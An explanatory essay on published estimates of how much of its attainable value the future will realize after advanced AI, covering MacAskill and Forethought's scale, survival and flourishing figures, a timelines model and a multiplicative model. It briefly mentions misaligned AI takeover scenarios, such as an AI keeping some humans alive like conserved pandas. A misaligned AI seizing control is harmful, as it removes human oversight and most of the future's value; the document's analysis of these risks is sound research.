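# How much of its attainable value will the future realize after advanced AI? The published estimates, their assumptions and their uses

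## What does it mean to say the future will realize a tenth of its attainable value?

Most research on humanity's long-run future has focused on how likely extinction is, or another disaster that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, and how to prevent it. Newer work compares how good the long run will be, if humanity survives the arrival of advanced AI, with how good it could have been. Some writers express this as a percentage. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) estimates that a future in which humanity survives will realize 5% to 10% of its attainable value. He worked on the question with Fin Moorhouse at Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to very capable AI.

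A figure like this needs a unit of value. Using population, wealth or years of life would assume an answer to the question of what makes a future good, on which moral views disagree. MacAskill and Moorhouse instead borrow a method from decision theory that derives numbers from comparisons between gambles.

### A scale made of gambles

The scale assigns 0 to extinction and 1 to a best feasible future, and the attainable value of the future is the difference between them. Extinction here means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, which means there is only a one in ten thousand chance of a better one. Such a future is extremely good but not perfect, and a better one can have a value above 1. The percentile is based on the probabilities that a much better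 informed observer would assign. MacAskill defines it this way because, if the top of the scale rose whenever the world's prospects improved, a change that made every possible outcome better might not show up in the percentage.

Gambles define the values between 0 (extinction) and 1 (a best feasible future). A future F that is better than extinction can be compared with a gamble that yields a best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. Having F for certain is better than the gamble when p is tiny and worse when p is close to 1, so at some p in between the two are equally good. That p is the value of F, because the gamble is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. A future worth 0.1 is therefore exactly as good as a 10% chance of a best feasible future with a 90% chance of extinction.

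*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025; finm is Moorhouse's user name), a summary of the argument, compares two options. The first is the certainty of a "common-sense utopia", a free and peaceful world of a hundred billion very happy people. The second is a gamble with a 10% chance of a truly best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. MacAskill and Moorhouse's intuition strongly favors the first, and anyone who stands by that intuition has to value the utopia above 0.1. We can find out how far above by raising the chance of the best future. If someone still prefers the utopia when that chance is 30%, prefers the gamble at 80%, and is indifferent at 60%, then the utopia is worth 0.6 to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse end up thinking that their intuition is mistaken.

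Refusing a gamble sets only a lower limit on the value of what is kept. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi report the common-sense intuition that no future could be good enough to justify giving up the same utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. This intuition implies that the utopia's value on the scale is at least 0.001.

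Equal steps on the scale are equally valuable. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55, because each is worth the same as a ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of getting a best feasible future instead of extinction. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* introduces the term "mostly-great" for a future worth more than 0.5, and "near-best", or "eutopia", for one worth more than 0.9. The essay uses the 0.5 line for convenience and attaches no special importance to crossing it.

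On this scale, a 60% chance of eutopia with a 40% chance of extinction is worth at least 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. That is more than any future that falls short of mostly-great, so one should hope for the gamble over any such future, even one that would look wonderful to people today. But a person can think the gamble has the higher value and still think it would be wrong to impose that risk on everyone else, so using the scale doesn't commit them to the view that only consequences matter.

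Each moral view has its own ranking of futures, and therefore its own best feasible future and its own scale. The distance from 0 to 1 may not matter equally on every view. In the discussion of the summary, MacAskill calls it a big mistake to assume that it does, since the shared endpoints are a product of the notation. Someone undecided between a view on which some future is worth 0.9 and another on which it is worth 0.01 has to decide how much is at stake on each view before averaging the two values.

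### Surviving and Flourishing

The 5% to 10% estimate applies only to futures in which humanity survives, and "survives" has a technical meaning. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with the economist Philip Trammell, divides the prospects of the future into two quantities. Surviving, or S, is the probability of avoiding, this century, an event that locks in a future of roughly zero value. Flourishing, or F, is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. (Strictly, F also assumes that no such event happens in later centuries.)

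"Roughly zero" means within 0.1 percentage points of zero. MacAskill and Trammell need some margin of this kind because, on many moral views, a world taken over by a misaligned AI probably still has at least a trace of value. If only a value of exactly zero counted as failing to survive, most current work on preventing AI takeover would count as work on Flourishing, which is not how anybody uses the words. With the margin, the classic takeover scenario, in which essentially all value disappears, counts as not surviving, even if the AI keeps some humans alive much as people now conserve giant pandas.

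The line between surviving and not surviving splits some categories that one might want to keep whole. An AI takeover that leads to a future worth 0.05% counts as not surviving, while one that leads to a future worth 3% counts as surviving and lowers F. The same applies to a human coup. Futures with astronomical amounts of suffering also fall under F, because their value is far below zero rather than near it. MacAskill and Trammell admit that this can be unintuitive but say they could not find a better division. They considered sorting futures by whether humans control them, but found that boundary too blurry. A figure for F may therefore already include part of what people ordinarily call AI risk, which matters when comparing estimates.

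### What a figure of 10% can refer to

F is an expected value, the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. Very different prospects can therefore have the same F. If there is a one in ten chance of the best feasible future, and the future is otherwise worth almost nothing, F is about 0.1. F is also 0.1 if the future is certain to be worth exactly a tenth of the best. The two prospects are equally good by the definition of the scale, even though no possible future in the first is worth a tenth of the best.

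A reader who sees "10%" on its own could also take it for the probability of a great outcome, the value of the most typical outcome, or an overall figure that already includes the risk of not surviving. These readings give different numbers in a simple model from *The case for trying to make good futures better*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The model assumes a 10% chance of extinction. If humanity survives, there is a 10% chance of a near-best future, and every other future is 1% as good as that. The table gives the near-best future a value of 1 and adds a variant in which the other futures are 30% as good.

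| Quantity | Other futures worth 1% | Other futures worth 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a near-best future, given survival | 10% | 10% |
| Expected value, given survival (F) | 10.9% | 37% |
| Typical (median) outcome, given survival | 1% | 30% |
| Expected value, with the risk of extinction included | 9.8% | 33.3% |

In the first column, three of the four quantities are near 10%. In the second, the probability of a near-best future is the same, but the expected value is more than three times as high, and the median changes the most. So an estimate of how likely a great future is cannot be used as an estimate of F unless we also know how much the other futures are worth.

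The two numbers are close when almost every future is either superb or nearly worthless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested one reason to expect this pattern, since many sufficiently good civilizations might approach the optimal course over time. MacAskill and Assadi call this all-or-nothing picture "Dichotomy" and argue against it. A dictator with permanent power could steer society toward almost any level of value, depending on what the dictator wanted. Different groups might also divide up the universe's resources, with only some using their share well, which would produce futures in the middle of the range. These seem good reasons to distinguish the two numbers, even if one finds Bostrom's suggestion attractive.

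### What "default" leaves out

Statements about the value of the future often include the phrase "by default", which has more than one meaning even within the Forethought essays.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* asks what share of futures would be mostly-great, given survival, if people made no more serious, coordinated effort to promote the best outcomes than they do today. Such effort means trying to bring about whatever is best, even if that turns out to be something unexpected. Someone devoted to helping the poor is not making it if they would carry on unchanged after learning that something else mattered more. MacAskill and Moorhouse think mostly-great futures would be very rare under this assumption. A person can agree and still expect future people to aim for a mostly-great future and achieve it.

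Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) adds deliberate effort to the analysis. It argues that a narrow target does not imply that the expected value of the future is barely above zero. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because people set out to build them. The essay examines whether future people will come to agree on what is good and act on it, or whether those who do could bargain with the rest. The range of 5% to 10% already reflects that analysis, so it is much higher than an estimate that ignored deliberate effort would be, and it does not describe a future in which nobody tries to reach the target.

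Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* uses "by default" in the first sense when it says that a near-best future is very unlikely by default, so people will need to try really hard to bring one about. MacAskill uses the phrase more loosely in his introduction to the series, where he writes that a flourishing future is unlikely by default partly because future people are unlikely to home in on it. Here the default includes whatever those people will do of their own accord, but not an unusual effort, beginning now, to change the course of events. Of the two meanings, the looser one fits F.

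### Why a low percentage need not mean a bleak world

A future that realizes a small percentage of its attainable value could still be very good, because the best attainable future may be extraordinarily good. Moorhouse has described a potential "missing mood" in this way of talking. Calling a future worth a small fraction of one percent makes it sound barren, but it could contain real joy and freedom and be far better than today's world would be without any harm or pain.

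If, for illustration, the best feasible future contained a billion times as much value as all of human history so far, a future that realized only 0.01% of that value would still contain a hundred thousand times as much as history has. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, the post that announced the series, uses Cockaigne, the mythical medieval land of plenty, to make the same point. Medieval peasants would probably take today's rich countries for Cockaigne, yet those countries are nowhere near perfect.

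Under the survival convention, "not surviving" means losing almost all potential value, which can happen in a world that nobody living there would call a catastrophe. A future locked in at 0.01% is within 0.1 points of zero, so strictly it counts as not surviving, however happy its people are. On a linear view, where attainable value grows in proportion to the resources used, a flourishing civilization that never left the solar system would also count as not surviving.

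### Values below zero, and views without a scale

A future can be worse than extinction, and the gamble method also covers such cases. If a 50–50 gamble between a future and a best feasible one is exactly as good as extinction, that future has a value of −1. An average of 0.1 can therefore include a chance of a future worse than extinction. For example, a 20% chance of a best feasible future, a 10% chance of one at −1 and a 70% chance of one close to zero average about 0.1.

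The probability that the future has negative value is disputed. OscarD (2024), in *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures*, draws the value of the future as a probability distribution that spans negative and positive values. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticizes a simple model in *No Easy Eutopia* that multiplies factors between 0 and 1 and so can never give a negative result. The review's examples of what the model misses include wildlife suffering on many planets and digital beings that receive no moral consideration. MacAskill and Trammell assume for their argument that F is positive. If F were negative, a better chance of survival would make the expected outcome worse.

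Other moral views do not fit on the scale at all. The method works only if the ranking of prospects satisfies John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's conditions for expected utility. Two of these conditions concern how the ranking treats mixtures of prospects. The other two, which some philosophers reject, are that any two prospects are comparable, and that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. *Incommensurability and Intransitivity in Longtermism* draws on Ruth Chang, who holds that two options can be "on a par", with neither better and yet the two not equal, and on Larry Temkin, who doubts that A must be better than C in every such case. If either of them is right about the long-run future, there may be no fact about what percentage of its attainable value a given future achieves.

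In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson raises a separate difficulty for views that add up value and are neutral about risk. He argues that the evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution with no defined expected value, such as a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the average never settles down as more samples are added. On those views, each particular future would still have a value, but F would be undefined.

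## What numbers have been published, and are they comparable?

A published percentage about the long-run future may be an estimate of F, of the chance of a superb outcome, or of the chance of a ruinous one. The table includes all three kinds. MacAskill estimated F at three points between 2022 and 2025. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor each estimated the chance of a near-best future. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, an older survey of AI safety and governance researchers, asked about "existential catastrophe", which covers both extinction and a permanent, drastic failure to reach humanity's potential.

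| Who and when | Quantity | Condition | Figure | How they reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, 2022 | Expected share of attainable value (F) | Humanity survives | Under 1% | Personal judgment |
| MacAskill, before August 2025 | F | Humanity survives | Near 10% | Judgment, after meeting new arguments |
| MacAskill, August 2025 | F | Humanity survives | 5% to 10% | Judgment, after studying those arguments |
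| MacAskill, January 2026 | Probability of a near-best future, with one factor left out | No AI takeover | 4.3% to 6.8% | Product of four estimates |
| Taylor, January 2026 | Probability of a near-best future, with one factor left out | No AI takeover | 14% to 27% | Product of four estimates |
| 75 researchers, August 2020 | Probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI | None | Median 10%, mean 23% | Survey answers |

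### MacAskill's changing estimate

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be. He raised his estimate to closer to 10% after meeting some of the arguments that later went into *Convergence and Compromise*. After working through them in more depth, he lowered it slightly, to the 5% to 10% that Forethought published in August 2025. The essay has two authors but attributes these percentages to MacAskill alone.

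The case for a higher estimate is that people may reach even a narrow target if they aim for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is more likely to happen through trade between people who hold the correct moral view and everyone else than through general agreement. For example, a minority who cared about the welfare of digital minds could pay the majority to treat them well, if the majority had to give up little to do so. An estimate of 10% doesn't require much confidence that this will happen, since a one in ten chance of a near-best future is enough to put F near 10%.

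The same essay gives the reasons for not making the estimate higher. People now agree on the value of health and wealth partly because both are useful for almost any purpose, and that agreement may end once everyone has plenty of them. Trade also works badly between groups that each want as many resources as possible for incompatible uses, and some groups may make threats instead of offers. Forethought attributes both revisions to the arguments as a whole and doesn't specify how many percentage points each argument contributed.

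The upward revision raised the figure roughly tenfold or more, while the later one at most halved it. Both came from thinking about arguments, not from new data. Other people considering the same arguments might reach different estimates, and some evidently do. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a surprising number of readers of their drafts believed even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing a mostly-great future, since under the right conditions the dictator would work out what is valuable and pursue it. Anyone who believes that should presumably put F well above 10%.

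### Figures that are only illustrations

Some of the numbers in *Better Futures* illustrate an argument. In the introduction, MacAskill supposes that the chance of surviving this century is greater than 80% and that the future, given survival, will be less than 10% as good as the best feasible futures. He describes these figures as close to his views. He rounds them to S = 0.8 and F = 0.1 for the arithmetic, then adds two more pairs to show what would follow if survival were more likely and the future after it worse.

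| S | F | S × F, the expected value with the risk of not surviving included |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 4.75% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99% |

The last column is a simple multiplication, which treats a future without survival as worth nothing. Only the top row is near what MacAskill believes. The F of 1% in the bottom row is easy to confuse with the 2022 estimate, which was an actual opinion about the same quantity.

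The two numbers in the top row also have different kinds of support. For survival, MacAskill can cite surveys and forecasting projects in which many people gave probabilities of catastrophe, but the figure for F rests on the arguments in the essays.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* again supposes that S is 80% and F is 10%, but this time in a world where a fairly high fraction of humans, aliens and AIs would come to share the same moral view under good conditions. If this favorable case had a probability of one half, and F were close to zero in all other cases, F overall would be only about 5%.

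For the opposite case, in which almost nobody's values converge, the essay supposes that the future will achieve one hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you held all the power. This number depends on how much power you start with and measures value by your own preferences, so it can't serve as an estimate of F either.

### A model of the chance of a near-best future

MacAskill and Taylor needed numbers to help decide whether people who want to reduce the risk of AI taking over should concentrate on the possibility that very advanced AI arrives soon. The answer depends partly on how much risk such people can remove and partly on how good the future would be without a takeover, since preventing one achieves less if the world would waste most of its potential anyway.

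Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter version of the essay, gives the formula. Write P for the probability of avoiding AI takeover and K for the value of the future if that succeeds. Let the subscript b stand for a baseline, such as doing nothing, and x for the best available action. For any given arrival date, the gain from acting is

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

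The term before the plus sign is the gain from making takeover less likely, and the rest is the gain from improving the future if there is no takeover. The model estimates K_b, the value of the future without takeover if nobody makes the extra effort.

For their estimate, MacAskill and Taylor assume that nearly all of the expected value comes from the chance of a near-best future. They then list what could prevent such a future in the next century. Fewer than 20 people might gain control of almost all the world's resources, or a war or an engineered pandemic might cause extinction or leave civilization permanently worse. Too few influential people might have "good-enough" values, ones that would lead them to the right view if they reflected well.

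Even if people start with good values, the future can lose value in two more ways. In a failure of reflection, people might lock in their values too early, suppress important ideas, or adopt ideas that corrupt their values. In a failure of aggregation, groups with different values might fail to trade, for example because of threats or because a majority bans something that a minority values highly.

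Each probability in the table is conditional on the world having avoided AI takeover and passed the tests in the rows above. The years stand for short, medium and long timelines for the arrival of very advanced AI.

| Probability of | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% | 76% | 80% | 75% |
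| Avoiding other catastrophes | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Good-enough values having power | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection and aggregation | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| Product, as published | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

MacAskill's result for 2035, for example, is 0.865 × 0.97 × 0.195 × 0.416, or about 0.068.

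The product should also include a fifth factor, the probability of a near-best future once the world has passed all four tests. MacAskill and Taylor had no strong opinion about how it varies with timelines, so they treated it as constant and set it to 1. A probability can't exceed 1, so the products are upper limits on the chance of a near-best future if the other estimates are right. If the fifth factor were 0.5, MacAskill's results would fall to about 2% to 3.5%.

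The ratios between the years would stay the same, because the fifth factor cancels. Forethought reports these ratios as the model's main result. The future is worth 30% to 50% more on medium timelines than on short ones, and 55% to 90% more on medium timelines than on long ones. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point on medium timelines would therefore do as much good as cutting it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points on short timelines.

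The comparison with long timelines contains a small error. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14. With that correction, Taylor's estimated advantage of medium over long timelines drops from 93% to about 75%. Medium timelines are still best for both.

### Where the probabilities come from

For concentration of power, Taylor starts with the chance that one country gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all the others. On short timelines, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of this and China 10%. The chance that a small group then seizes control is about 22% in the American case and 50% in the Chinese one. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, so the table shows a 76% chance of avoiding it. On long timelines, Taylor puts the risk of a coup in the United States at only 7%, but China's chance of gaining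 the advantage rises to 50%.

Medium timelines do best in large part because a very fast transition gives institutions little time to prevent a coup, while a late one is more likely to leave China's government in the lead, which both authors consider worse for the long run. A longer wait also gives governments more time to adopt AI tools that could improve their decisions, but it exposes the world to more years of pandemic and war risk before more advanced AI can help reduce it.

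The remaining rows depend on looser judgments. Taylor calls the numbers in them illegible guesses, and MacAskill feels particularly unsure about reflection and aggregation. An open society probably helps the best ideas win. But if highly persuasive AI-generated ideas corrupted people's values, a state with tight control over information might cope better, which would favor a world led by China.

The last row of the table assumes that the world has already avoided takeover, coups and catastrophe. That would have been harder on a short timeline, so success there is stronger evidence that the society is competent. Taylor therefore makes a larger favorable adjustment to the guesses for short timelines than for long ones.

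Most of the gap between MacAskill's and Taylor's results comes from the row on good-enough values, where Taylor's probabilities are three to four times MacAskill's. MacAskill gives some weight to the idea that only people who already have some sympathy with utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total wellbeing, have good-enough values. If he used Taylor's 65% for 2035 and kept his other numbers, his result would rise from 0.068 to about 0.23, close to Taylor's 0.27.

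MacAskill and Taylor don't put much weight on the exact results. Before the exercise, they expected the future to be better on longer timelines. Afterward, they thought that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have favored shorter ones. They attach more importance to the conceptual point that the value of preventing takeover depends on what the world would do afterward.

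### From a probability to an expected value

Converting these products into expected values requires an assumption about the value of futures that are not near-best. In the model, those futures contribute almost nothing. The next table uses the 2035 figures, gives a near-best future a value of 1, and shows how the expected value changes under different assumptions about the rest.

| Average value of the other futures | MacAskill | Taylor |
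|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8% | 27% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 27.7% |
| 5% | 11.5% | 30.7% |
| 30% | 34.8% | 48.9% |

Assuming that the other futures are worth 1% makes little difference. At 5%, they account for about 40% of the expected value on MacAskill's numbers. At 30%, they account for most of it, and the two authors' expected values are much closer together than their probabilities. Two people's estimates of F can therefore differ as much because of what they think a mediocre future is worth as because of how likely they think a great one is.

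The ratios depend on this assumption too. On MacAskill's numbers, the future is worth just over 50% more on medium timelines than on short ones if futures that fall short of near-best are worthless. The advantage shrinks to about 25% if those futures are worth 5% each, and to about 5% if they are worth 30%. So the claim that the future is worth 30% to 50% more on medium timelines depends on the premise that falling short of a near-best future loses nearly all the value.

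The scales also have different zero points. Forethought assigns 0 to the future after an AI takeover, whereas zero on the F scale is extinction. The two scales match only if a takeover leaves nothing of value.

Suppose instead that a takeover leads to a future worth 2% of the best. MacAskill's 0.068 then becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.068, or about 8.7%, on a scale where extinction is zero. But the definition of F counts a world worth 2% as surviving, so F must also include the takeover worlds. With a one in five chance of takeover, the average is 0.8 × 8.7% + 0.2 × 2%, or about 7.3%. The two corrections nearly cancel with these numbers, but may not with others.

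The model also counts extinction from war or pandemics as a loss, while F leaves it out. MacAskill thinks such catastrophes reduce the future's expected value by about 3%, and that extinction accounts for half of that, so leaving out extinction would raise his 2035 result by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

### What a survey about catastrophe can tell us

Many more people have answered surveys about the long-run future, but the questions are usually about the chance of disaster. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* went to 135 researchers in August 2020 and received 75 replies. Its main purpose was to find out which routes to catastrophe they thought most likely. Respondents' median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time was 10%, and the mean was 23%. For the next 50 years, the median was 5% and the mean was 12%.

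The definition covers the quality of the future. A catastrophe counted as due to AI if developing, deploying or governing AI differently could have avoided it. This included cases where humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

Read literally, the answers are hard to reconcile with MacAskill's estimate. Someone who expected the future to realize 5% to 10% of its attainable value would think a drastic shortfall very likely. If better decisions about AI could prevent much of that shortfall, this person should have given a probability far above 10%. Perhaps the typical respondent was much more optimistic than MacAskill. It seems just as plausible that many respondents took humanity's potential to mean something more modest than the best feasible future, such as a safe and prosperous world.

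The definition also gives no threshold for "drastically", so one respondent might count the loss of a tenth of the future's value while another counts only the loss of at least nine tenths. Even with an agreed threshold, a probability of catastrophe wouldn't determine the expected value. For example, if the chance of catastrophe is 10% and catastrophic futures are counted as worthless, the expected value is about 86% of the attainable value when the other futures realize 95% of it on average, and 27% when they realize 30%.

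The format may also have affected the answers. Respondents chose from a fixed list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers look more normal. The survey is now more than six years old, so it records what people in one field believed before the recent advances in AI.

### Which figures answer the same question?

MacAskill's estimates from 2022 to 2025 all concern the expected value of the future given survival, so it makes sense to compare them. The comparison is slightly loose because the 2022 figure is a share of what the future "might be", while the later work fixes the top of the scale at the 99.99th percentile. A reader who imagined a higher maximum in 2022 would assign a lower percentage to the same future.

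The timelines model's results can be included in this comparison once they are corrected for scale and for the value of the other futures. MacAskill's results are then broadly compatible with his estimate of 5% to 10%, as long as mediocre futures are worth little. This is a check on his consistency, not independent support, since he made both sets of guesses within about half a year. Taylor's results point to a considerably higher F, at least 14% on each timeline if the missing fifth factor is close to 1. If that factor were 0.3 and the other futures were worth almost nothing, Taylor's figures would fall to between about 4% and 8%, and most of the apparent disagreement with MacAskill would disappear.

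## How could a prosperous and peaceful future still lose most of its value?

MacAskill's low estimate of F doesn't rest on expecting war, tyranny or poverty. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that a future free of all three, the "common-sense utopia" of the gambles above, could still lose much of its value. In this utopia, a hundred billion happy people live on Earth or beyond it, as they choose. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose among many cultures and communities. Bargaining has replaced war, science advances without endangering anyone, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.

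On a view that MacAskill and Moorhouse call "easygoing liberalism", a prosperous and peaceful future is at least mostly-great. This view values people living the lives they want, so wealth and freedom are nearly enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse respond by listing mistakes that could persist in such a future without anyone there complaining.

History gives some reason to expect mistakes of this kind. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishments, and often it wasn't obvious even to the victims that these practices were wrong. Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues from this record that our own society is probably also guilty of some serious wrong without knowing it. Williams adds that a society can be badly wrong in many ways, so at least one may be likely even if each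 is unlikely. For example, if there were twelve independent candidates, each with a 10% chance of being a serious wrong, the chance that at least one is would be about 72%.

Unlike Williams, who is concerned with wrongdoing, MacAskill and Moorhouse are concerned with lost value, whoever is to blame for it. Their main present-day example is farming, in which tens of billions of animals a year lead miserable lives. They think this suffering may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. But we have to look at particular cases like this to judge how much value a mistake would lose, because we can't work that out from an argument that some mistake is likely.

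### The wrong number of people

Whether a hundred billion is a good number of people depends on population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes. On the total view, a population's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some positive level, and a life below that level makes the world worse even if the person is glad to be alive. On a variable-value view, both total and average wellbeing count.

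Suppose the same resources could support either a hundred billion people with a lifetime wellbeing of 100 each, or ten trillion people with a lifetime wellbeing of 10 each. On the total view, the larger population has ten times the value of the smaller one, so a society that chose the smaller would lose 90% of the value it could have had. On a critical-level view with the level at 20, each member of the larger population contributes −10, so that world is worse than an empty one. People in either world would not learn from their own experience which view was right.

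The larger the future could be, the more value could be lost. On some views, a galaxy full of flourishing life could be worth billions of times as much as a civilization that never left the solar system. People in the smaller civilization would have no reason to notice the loss, since a bigger society wouldn't have made any of them better off.

The length of lives matters too. A society might create digital minds that each run for a single task and then shut down. Such a mind could be happy at every moment, yet its total wellbeing over its lifetime might fall below the critical level. A future full of these lives would then have negative value.

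MacAskill has not settled on an answer either. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft he describes as a first stab, he proposes a new theory meant to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the total view's implication that for any utopia, there is a better world consisting of an enormous number of lives barely worth living.

### The wrong treatment of digital beings

MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) predicts that almost all future beings will be digital. Digital beings could reproduce much faster than humans, use less energy, live in places that would kill us, and travel between stars more easily. If they have moral status, most of the future's value depends on how their lives go. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 beings are digital, and each digital being has a tenth of the wellbeing it could have had. On the total view, that world achieves only about 10% of its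 potential, even if every human life is ideal.

The common-sense utopia contains little digital suffering, but it could still lose most of its attainable value. Humans might own digital minds as they own software today, and those minds might have only mildly pleasant lives when they could have had superb ones. If death is bad in itself, switching off digital minds or heavily altering them could also be a harm on an enormous scale. Owning a being with moral status may also be wrong, even if the being enjoys its work.

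Giving digital beings every right that humans have could also be a mistake. If they could vote, they would soon have enough votes to decide how society is run. Anyone who thinks human values are distinctively important might see that as the loss of almost everything worthwhile. No cautious middle option is acceptable on all these views.

MacAskill thinks the companies that build digital beings will probably train them not to speak up for themselves when they are treated badly, because the companies profit from owning them. If he is right, an absence of complaints would be very weak evidence of good treatment.

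### The wrong account of wellbeing

Philosophers have three main theories of what makes a life go well. According to hedonism, only the quality of conscious experience matters. Objective-list theories add goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, which benefit people whether or not they enjoy them. According to preference-satisfaction theories, wellbeing is getting what one wants.

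Today these theories rarely disagree about how to help someone. Money, health and education are useful for almost any purpose, and the things people want usually make their experiences better too. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the theories to different curves drawn through the same few data points, which agree where we have data but can diverge widely beyond it.

A civilization that can design minds would be far outside the range of existing data. It might fill the future with "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss with no real autonomy or growth. This could be close to ideal under hedonism but almost worthless under an objective-list theory. The civilization might instead support rich lives of friendship, striving and discovery. If only experience matters, those lives could be a tremendous waste of resources that might have produced far more happiness. It might also create a population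 with wants that are trivial to satisfy. Its members would get everything they wanted, but they might have little positive experience and few of the goods on any objective list.

The inhabitants of each of these futures could sincerely approve of their world, so their approval would be weak evidence of its value. It would be even weaker evidence if people could engineer preferences, because they could make themselves or their children content with mediocre circumstances.

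### Other mistakes, and why they are easy to miss

The rest of the list ranges from familiar disputes to very strange ones. A society might tolerate some suffering to protect autonomy when it should give suffering much more weight. It might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. It might create vast numbers of identical lives, each as good as possible, and miss the value of variety.

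A society might also care too little about later generations. If each year counts for 2% less than the one before, a benefit 500 years away has to be about 24,000 times as large as a benefit today to count equally. The list also includes stranger failures, such as not making deals with distant civilizations that we can never contact, and getting the ethics of infinite value wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the list to be far from complete.

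They also offer a psychological explanation of why utopia can seem close. People tend to think their lives would be nearly perfect if they had one more thing, but raise their standards once they get it. Our picture of an ideal society may work the same way. However, someone who gets used to a good life at least notices that something is missing, and the inhabitants of a flawed utopia might never notice.

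### Value as a product of factors

A list of possible mistakes doesn't show that a single one would be enough to ruin a future. If value were the sum of five equally important goods, a society that failed on one and did well on the others would still have most of the attainable value. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a model in which the goods are multiplied instead, so doing badly on one greatly lowers the total. A world of happy and free clones might then fall far short because it lacks diversity.

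When scores are multiplied, a single low one makes the product low even if the rest are high. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but have a product of only 0.021. Many small shortfalls can also greatly reduce the product. Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, points out that ten factors at 0.9 each have a product of about 0.35.

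The model produces a distribution of futures by treating the score on each factor as a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely and each score independent of the rest. Each score averages 1/2, and the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means, so with N factors the mean value of the future is (1/2)ᴺ. With five factors the mean is 1/32, or about 0.031, and the median is 0.009. A small number of very good futures raise the mean above the value of nearly three quarters of futures (the 75th percentile is 0.034).

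These numbers are not yet shares of attainable value, because the top of that scale is a future at the 99.99th percentile and not a perfect score on every factor. Forethought's discussion of the model uses the 99.9th percentile, which is 0.48, but its formal definition uses the 99.99th. For five factors, the probability that the product exceeds x is

1 − x(1 + t + t²/2 + t³/6 + t⁴/24), where t = −ln x.

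This probability is one in ten thousand when x is about 0.64. The average future in the model therefore realizes 0.031 / 0.64, or about 5%, of attainable value.

To count as mostly-great, a future needs five factor scores whose product is above 0.32, which is half of 0.64. A future with a score below 0.32 on any one factor therefore can't qualify, even if the other four scores are perfect. Only about 0.6% of futures qualify, which is below the rough 1% threshold MacAskill and Moorhouse use for calling the target narrow. With four factors instead of five, about 1.5% would qualify.

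About 14% of the model's futures are worth less than 0.1% of attainable value, so they don't count as survival under the definition of Surviving. Excluding them raises the average to about 5.7%.

The table shows how the results change under different assumptions. *How to Make the Future Better* gives the mean for perfectly correlated factors, where a society gets the same score on every factor. The other variations and all the rescaled figures are new calculations, not Forethought's. In the version with second tries, society draws each score twice and keeps the better one.

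| Version of the model | Mean | 99.99th percentile | Mean as a share of attainable value | Chance of a mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent factors | 0.031 | 0.64 | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| Three independent factors | 0.125 | 0.92 | 14% | 4.5% |
| Ten independent factors | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Five factors, perfectly correlated | 0.167 | 1.00 | 17% | 13% |
| Five independent factors, each between 0.5 and 1 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 29% | 8% |
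| Five independent factors, each with a second try | 0.13 | 0.80 | 16% | 4% |
| Average of five independent factors, not their product | 0.5 | 0.92 | 55% | 62% |

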